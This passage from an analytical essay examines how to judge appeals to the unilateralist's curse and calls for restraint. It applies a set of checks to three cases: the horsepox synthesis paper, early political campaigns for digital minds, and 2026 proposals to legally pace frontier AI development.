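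People respond to this kind of evidence. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* reports on a programme to promote home solar panels in 58 American towns. Organisers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't. Those organisers may have been keener or more persuasive, but three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 participants found the same effect, which came from what people thought the organiser believed about solar panels.

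### Sincere and wrong, or insincere and right

The same-limit test gives evidence about the invoker's motive, not about whether his argument is right, so a proposer who can check the argument directly should do that first. Similarly, an organiser's solar panels show what she believes about solar power, but they don't make it a better investment for her neighbours. *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices* cites research in which people found climate scientists more credible if they had small carbon footprints. A climatologist who flies every week may be a hypocrite, but her measurements are no less accurate.

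Sometimes taking a personal risk does test the belief behind it. *Explaining costly religious practices* gives the example of someone who eats blue mushrooms. Eating them makes his claim that they are safe more credible, and if he is still healthy a week later, that is evidence about the mushrooms too. Holding back provides no such evidence about whether a danger is real. A chemist who gives up ten years of work because she fears that a compound could become a weapon shows that her fear is sincere. But if the compound would have been useless as a weapon, nobody may ever find out, and her sacrifice may persuade other chemists to abandon similar work needlessly.

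The test can also be unfair to people who have nothing to lose. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) makes the strongest case for demanding a stake. Taleb and Sandis argue that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. Their model is Hammurabi's code, which put a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector, so the threat gives him a reason not to hide a weakness. They also think forecasters should lose something when they are wrong.

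That standard would let a proposer ignore the retired virologist, even though the reason for it doesn't apply to her. The builder needs a stake because he profits from cutting corners, whereas she gains nothing if the laboratory keeps quiet. A financial stake could even make her less reliable by giving her a reason to prefer one answer. Taleb and Sandis count damage to a reputation as a stake and don't require people to risk the same kind of harm they might cause, so she could put her name to a specific prediction about what would happen if the genome were released.

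Their rule also applies to the proposer, who is usually the one about to endanger others. If she publishes the genome and somebody uses it to start an epidemic, strangers will bear nearly all the harm. Since she risks almost nothing herself, she can't reasonably demand that the virologist take a risk.

Taleb and Sandis also argue that people who share the risks of their decisions tend to have sounder judgment, because those with poor judgment drop out. Bad drivers who share the risks of the road eventually stop driving, and unskilled forecasters who bet their own money eventually go bankrupt. This works where people make many similar decisions and are removed by their mistakes. It is little help with a one-time decision, such as whether a laboratory should publish a virus genome.

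A rich incumbent can pass the same-limit test and still be gatekeeping. Suppose a company with $500 million in the bank proposes that everyone in its industry delay new products for a year, and a start-up has enough money for nine months. The same limit would apply to both, but it would bankrupt the start-up and leave the company with one fewer competitor. A gatekeeper in that position would lose little by accepting the limit. If only 30% of such gatekeepers would refuse, acceptance lowers the chance of gatekeeping only from 30% to 27%. Proposals by leading AI companies to limit their own pace need the same scrutiny.

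Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this problem among states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the advantage from such AI were large enough, an aggressive government could make the sacrifices needed to look peaceful, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. A commitment is therefore convincing only if an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. They also point out that intentions can change, because new people take office or the same people change their minds once they have more power. A laboratory may likewise stop keeping its promise when its director is replaced.

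### Making the costs fairer

People can agree on limits before they know whose work those limits will restrict. If five laboratories decide in January which kinds of results to hold back for review, none knows which of them will have such a result in June, so each has a reason to choose a rule it would accept for itself. The American microbiologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA in 1974 were limiting research they wanted to do themselves. A rule proposed the week after a newcomer announces her plans deserves more suspicion, although the danger may have become known only then.

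An advance promise works best if breaking it has serious consequences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes several ways of attaching penalties or burdens to AI commitments. A company can make a public promise that will embarrass it if it backs out, which theorists call tying one's hands. It can also accept a continuing burden, such as regular checks on its systems. The continuing burden is more useful if the invoker's successor might feel differently, because continuing to bear it shows that the commitment still holds.

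Compensation helps when the same limit would hurt one side much more than the other. Suppose a six-month delay would cost the start-up $200,000, and the established company says the product has a 10% chance of doing $5 million of damage to the public. The expected damage is $500,000, so if the company believes its own figures and cares about the public, it should think the delay worth $200,000. Refusing to contribute anything would suggest that it doesn't, though a small charity raising the same objection might be unable to afford a contribution. Compensation also carries risks, because people may propose dangerous projects to be paid for dropping them, and a rich company may be glad to buy off a competitor. It is safer to cover only the costs of waiting, let an outsider set the amount, and fix a date when the delay ends.

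When two laboratories are competing for recognition, the one asking its rival to hold back a result could agree to publish jointly once it is safe, or both could leave dated, sealed copies with a journal to prove when each made the discovery. The rival can then wait without losing its claim, and the laboratory that asked for the delay no longer gains by overtaking it. If that laboratory still wants the delay after agreeing to these terms, the rival has more reason to believe that the concern about danger is sincere.

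A public record of the invoker's own restraint is harder to fake than a promise, because he has already given something up. Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible. A state with such a reputation also has more to lose by breaking its word. An invoker could keep a dated list of projects he dropped or delayed, with his reasons and the names of the people he consulted. An outsider could hold any entries too dangerous to publish. The list should also include the times he went ahead against advice, since anyone can look restrained by listing only the projects he gave up, including those he never much wanted.

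The eleventh foundation learns that the man who said ten refusals should settle the matter works for one of the two funders backing a competing project. He would gain if the foundation withdrew, and he has nothing to lose. The foundation asks whether his employer would also turn down any project that ten others had declined, and the employer agrees in writing to do so for three years. The foundation can then put somewhat more trust in claims of his that it can't check, but it has already checked the ten refusals, and they still count as about three.

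## Three cases judged from start to finish

The eleventh foundation is imaginary, so it could always get the facts a check required. In real disputes some of those facts are missing, and a check may then support only part of a verdict or none at all.

### Publishing the horsepox synthesis

According to Berger (2024), Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee in 2016 that they had synthesised horsepox, an extinct virus, for about $100,000. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but a related virus causes smallpox. Members of the committee, and later American biosecurity experts, feared that publishing the methods would help somebody make smallpox.

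In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined that one scientist out of 100 decides to pursue research that ought to be left alone. Even if each scientist had only a 1% chance of making that mistake, at least one would make it about 63% of the time.

The first check is whether the case meets the argument's conditions. At that price, many other laboratories could probably have afforded the work, but nobody knows how many considered it and decided it was too dangerous. They may have left it alone because they saw little to gain. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the project had a weak scientific case as a smallpox vaccine and an even weaker business case. If so, the other laboratories' inaction is weak evidence that the work was dangerous. The researchers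 also had a commercial funder, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, whose aims would have overlapped only partly with those of the critics.

The decision to publish fits the argument better than the decision to make the virus. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). An author who can keep submitting needs only one acceptance, so the most favourable editor decides. In the bell-curve model, a paper of value −1 would get past at least one of three journals 40% of the time, and at least one of ten 82% of the time. The two rejections are evidence of danger only if the editors thought the paper was dangerous, rather than dull or unsuitable.

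According to the earlier table, each of 100 independent scientists should be 96% sure before acting. But the size of the possible harm matters more here than the number of scientists. Suppose a smallpox outbreak would kill ten million people. If publishing raises the chance of an outbreak by one in a million, the expected toll is ten deaths. If it raises the chance by one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 1,000. Nobody has a good way to choose between these invented figures, and a laboratory would face the same problem even if it were the only one able to do the work.

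The work also had possible benefits. By Berger's account, the researchers wanted to show that such a synthesis was possible and to develop a virus that could attack cancer. Epstein (2023) writes in *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* that the virus was also a vaccine candidate. Noyce and Evans replied to the criticism in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, writing that their work shows that probably no viral pathogen is beyond the reach of synthetic biology.

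*Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* partly defends the experiment by arguing that it demonstrated an ability scientists already assumed existed. No policy can take that ability away. If this is right, hostile groups learned little from the news that somebody had done it. Defenders also learned little, which reduces one of the benefits the researchers claimed, unless the demonstration persuaded officials who had been ignoring the experts.

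The defence also works better for the announcement than for the paper, because knowing that something is possible is different from having a description of how to do it. Inglesby argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that publishing the process lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox.

Reversibility is therefore the check that counts most heavily for restraint. David Evans, who led the work, described it at a WHO meeting in November 2016. Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, the WHO published its report of the meeting in May, and the journal *Science* reported the story to a wider audience in July. By January 2018, only the details were left to withhold, and nobody could recall them once they were in print. Waiting a few months for an outside review would probably have done little harm, since a company can show its methods to regulators in confidence while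 it develops a vaccine.

There is less evidence about which way the field errs. Scientists win credit for being first, which favours publishing, but Evans also faced a good deal of public criticism, which might make the next researcher more careful. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) reports that hardly anyone seemed to notice when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of the smallpox virus. People may have thought vaccinia less worrying, or the first synthesis may have made the second seem normal. I wouldn't conclude much from one episode, but it doesn't suggest that fear of blame has paralysed the field.

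The WHO committee couldn't advise against making a virus that already existed. It could still have advised on publication, but editors had the final say, and they considered the paper one journal at a time. A single panel voting before any journal saw the paper would have removed that problem. Inglesby wants stronger oversight of experiments that could start a pandemic, while *Biosecurity implications* calls for rules that make misuse harder without broadly damaging research. A panel that reviewed only the few most dangerous papers might satisfy both.

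Both sides did get a hearing, but late. PLOS Pathogens gave Noyce and Evans space to answer their critics and published Inglesby's commentary in October 2018, more than eight months after the paper appeared. An open debate also has to stay general, because a critic who said exactly which steps the paper had made easier would be pointing them out to people who might misuse them. A confidential reviewer could have examined those details with both sides before publication.

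Neither Lewis nor Inglesby had an obvious stake in keeping this paper out of print, and a rule against publishing such methods would bind Tonix's competitors as much as Tonix. It is unknown whether the critics have ever held back comparable work of their own, but this matters little because anyone can examine their main argument without trusting them.

Invoking the curse was principled restraint if it was done to ask the researchers to withhold the details until an independent review. The curse is a weaker argument against ever making the virus, because that argument depends on how many other laboratories actually considered making it and declined.

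### Asking advocates for digital minds to wait

The horsepox paper has already been published, whereas *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* is about a choice that hasn't been made yet. In its example, AI companies announce systems that are much more likely than earlier ones to deserve moral consideration. Ten organisations that want to prevent the mistreatment of such systems each decide whether to make the subject a major issue in national politics. Nine rightly conclude that it is too early, but the tenth goes ahead. As before, the chance that none of the ten errs is about 35% if each is 90% reliable, and about 74% if each is 97% reliable.

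The example assumes that waiting is right, but a real organisation doesn't know that. If acting now were right and all ten had to agree, they would agree to act only 35% of the time. Someone could therefore use the same figure to criticise either lone campaigners or the need for consensus.

The conditions hold more clearly in the example than outside it. Advocates' goals overlap a good deal, and any organisation could start a campaign. But according to the essay, work in the field is somewhat coordinated now, though it will probably become less so as the field grows. People who coordinate tend to make the same mistakes, so ten refusals today could amount to far fewer than ten independent judgments. Anyone invoking the curse would have to say which organisations had considered the idea and whether they had done so separately.

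The formula for randomising gives a rough idea of how much caution is needed. Suppose politicising the subject is equally likely to be good or harmful, both mistakes are equally bad, and the ten organisations can't talk to each other. The table compares their options.

| What the ten organisations do | Harmful campaign starts | Good campaign never starts |
|---|---|---|
| All act on every favourable judgment (90% reliable) | 65% | practically never |
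| All act on about 26% of favourable judgments | 23% | 7% |
| All seek criticism first, reach 97%, then act on every favourable judgment | 26% | practically never |
| All vote, and six must be in favour | under 0.02% | about 0.2% |

Criticising plans protects nearly as well as dropping three quarters of the plans that look good, and it loses almost no good campaigns. The improvement to 97% is only an assumption, but an organisation told to wait can fairly offer to have its plan criticised instead.

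According to the essay, this would involve the organisation rechecking the facts behind its plan, looking for considerations it had left out, evaluating the plan by a second method, and imagining that the campaign had failed and asking why. These checks matter because people tend to favour their own ideas. The essay adds that the groups most willing to take risks will act alone most often, and suggests that the boldest may carry out their plans less well.

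Both choices could do lasting harm, so we can't use the reversibility check to favour either side without an estimate of how fast the science of digital minds will improve.

It is also unclear whether advocates tend to act alone too often or too rarely. The essay relies on experiments in which professionals and laypeople usually acted alone too often. But campaigning for the rights of software may invite ridicule, which would hold people back. Nobody seems to have measured either effect among the people who would make this decision.

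No authority governs these organisations, so a vote among them is the most natural procedure. The AI systems would have the most at stake if they deserve moral consideration, but they wouldn't have a vote. This doesn't favour either side, because a campaigner who wants to wait has no better claim to speak for the systems than one who wants to start now.

The essay's passage on bargaining suggests what an organisation could reasonably demand in return for waiting. In its example, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, but both would rather take a patient, technical approach than have the two campaigns run at once.

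Suppose that each organisation scores the outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Only its own campaign goes ahead | 10 |
| Both take the patient approach | 6 |
| Both campaigns go ahead | 2 |
| Only the other's campaign goes ahead | 0 |

With these invented scores, each organisation does better by launching its campaign whatever the other does, but if both launch, each gets 2 when both could have had 6. If the first organisation agrees to wait and the lobbyists carry on, it gets 0, so it should first demand that the lobbyists wait too. The agreement should cover any step that would push the subject into party politics, because a ban on "AI rights movements" would restrict only one of the two organisations.

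It could also ask for the others' reasons in writing, a vote it has some chance of winning, and a date for revisiting the question. An event might work better than a date. In the essay's example, the organisations start deliberating because companies have announced a new kind of system, and another such announcement could automatically reopen the question.

The essay mentions two further incentives for the organisation not to act alone. The others can make the alternative more attractive, for instance by helping to fund research that the organisation wants done, or they can offer support on another issue in exchange for its restraint on this one. Not every group could offer them, but a group that offers no reasons, no vote and no date is asking for an indefinite veto.

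The essay advises everybody in the field, so there is no particular invoker whose losses we could check. As general advice it is principled restraint, because it asks everyone to consult and criticise before acting. Anyone who used it to stop one named campaign would still have to supply the refusals, the estimate of how the science will improve, and the terms of the delay.

### Slowing frontier AI

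In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the most advanced AI models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the period, before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones.

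David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks thinks large laboratories can afford the fixed costs and start-ups can't.

Neither man appears to name the unilateralist's curse, and neither needs it for his argument. The usual argument for pacing is about competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The curse may still play some part in such a race, but a figure of 60 or 90 days can't be derived from the number of laboratories, so the calculation of extra caution doesn't apply here. The other checks still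 apply, at least in part, because they suit almost any request for restraint.

The first issue is delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the series, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The proposed wait would gain much less time than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

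A two-month delay is easy to defend if developers use the time for testing, and hard to describe as a ban. But Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure many more diseases. If he is right, some people will die because the cures arrive two months later. Lifland objects that the wait is too short, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

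The companies' staff describe a group that leans towards speed, which supports some outside restraint. Sacks disagrees about the danger, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the concern is "becoming a panic". If he is right about the risks, the companies could be moving at a sensible pace despite the pressure.

#### Whom the rules would bind

The waiting period would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, so it formally passes the same-limit test. But a leading company gives up little under a limit that binds everyone. Suppose the leader finishes a model in March and a rival finishes an equally good one in June. If each must wait 75 days before using its model for research, the leader is still three months ahead.

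The steps Anthropic takes alone are better evidence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. It will also try a 14-day wait of its own. If its rivals don't match this, each wait shortens a three-month lead by about a sixth.

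The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require, but it may matter more than the six-week training delay. Lifland estimates that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, while keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would set back the two milestones above by about two and four weeks respectively.

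Anthropic may also recover some of what it gives up. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, and that rivals then took more interest in those practices. That may be good for safety, but it means Anthropic gives up less by following the practices, which makes them weaker proof of sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but still thinks his commercial ambitions come first, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the November essay.

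In September, Sacks proposed a stricter test when he told the laboratories to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But a company that slows down alone may lose its place without slowing anyone else. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes something in between. One company would pause its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if the others didn't follow. This limits what the company could lose, so "we can't stop alone" is not a complete answer to Sacks. Irving also doubts that promising to pause once others do is any easier, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. A trial would be far more convincing than another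 essay, though refusing to try one wouldn't prove that Anthropic is gatekeeping.

#### Whether smaller firms would pay more

Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. If complying cost $5 million a year, a laboratory with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. It is less clear whether the start-up would have to comply.

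The waiting period, as Amodei describes it, covers frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a firm that adapts a small model for law offices wouldn't have to wait. It might still face requirements for testing and evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objects to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of the amount associated with leading models. A cutoff that low could cover companies far from the frontier.

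Raising the cutoff would answer much of his objection, but it could leave out smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these too, because people can download them and strip their safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, adds that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. That answers the claim that regulation must favour incumbents, but it can't establish whether this law would. To judge that, people need a settled cutoff and an estimate of what a firm just above it would pay.

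#### Who would decide

Six weeks before the November essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

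Safety advocates complained that this made a dangerous model harder to stop. So some critics have accused the company of wanting rules that are too heavy, and others of wanting rules that are too light. Both could be right about the same law if it burdened small firms with paperwork but rarely blocked a large one.

Requiring two bodies to agree before blocking a model reduces wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous models through. Using the earlier error rates, suppose that the department and the court each misjudge a model 16% of the time, independently. If both must agree, they fail to block 29% of dangerous models and wrongly block 2.5% of safe ones. If the department can decide alone, both figures are 16%.

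The November essay proposes a larger role for government. Officials could use a defined procedure to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects disputed judgment calls under any procedure, but would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. Amodei also wants federal law to set mainly minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports that passage. But a company that can't offer a different model in every state may have to satisfy the strictest state's rules, which gives the most cautious state something close to a veto. By the earlier reasoning, that is justified only where the possible harm is far larger than the benefit.

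Karpf's sharpest question is whether the evaluators can be independent. If they earn a fifth as much as the staff around them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking, and if the company's backers pay them well, they are hardly independent. The October draft let laboratories pay their evaluators and required no licence. The November essay calls for testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations. This is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of pay.

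Have the dissenters been heard? Amodei has at least answered one of Sacks's arguments. Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, and Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. The two sides have only exchanged assertions about the costs to small firms. Start-ups have the relevant information, and their accounts would be more useful than another exchange between a large company and a presidential adviser.

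The case for some binding limit doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, since the race would exist no matter who described it. The charge of gatekeeping remains unresolved until lawmakers decide the cutoff, the cost and how independent the evaluators must be.

### The verdicts side by side

"Too thin" in the table means that facts nobody has yet supplied could reverse the verdict.

| Check | Publishing the horsepox synthesis | Politicising digital minds early | Slowing frontier AI |
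|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case meet the conditions? | Partly, and better for publishing than for making the virus | Yes in the example; too thin for the real field | Mostly no, because it is mainly a race |
| How much extra caution? | A great deal, mainly because of the possible harm | Substantial, but outside criticism could replace much of it | Doesn't carry over |
| Can people undo it, and what does waiting cost? | No, and a short delay looked cheap: supports restraint | Lasting harm either way: too thin | Supports a limited wait if developers use the time |
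| Which way does the group err? | Perhaps towards action: too thin | Too thin | Towards speed, by the staff's own account; Sacks disputes the danger |
| Who decides? | One editor at a time: supports a panel | Supports a vote with a date for review | Government, in the November plan; evaluators' independence unsettled |
| Have dissenters been heard? | Yes, but only after publication | Too thin until somebody names a campaign | In public, yes; on small firms' costs, too thin |
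| Does the invoker share the costs? | No obvious gain; past restraint unknown | No particular invoker to check | Partly: 14 days alone, against 60 to 90 for everyone |
| Overall | Principled restraint on publishing the details | Principled as general advice; too thin against any one group | Some binding limit is defensible; too thin to settle the charge of capture |
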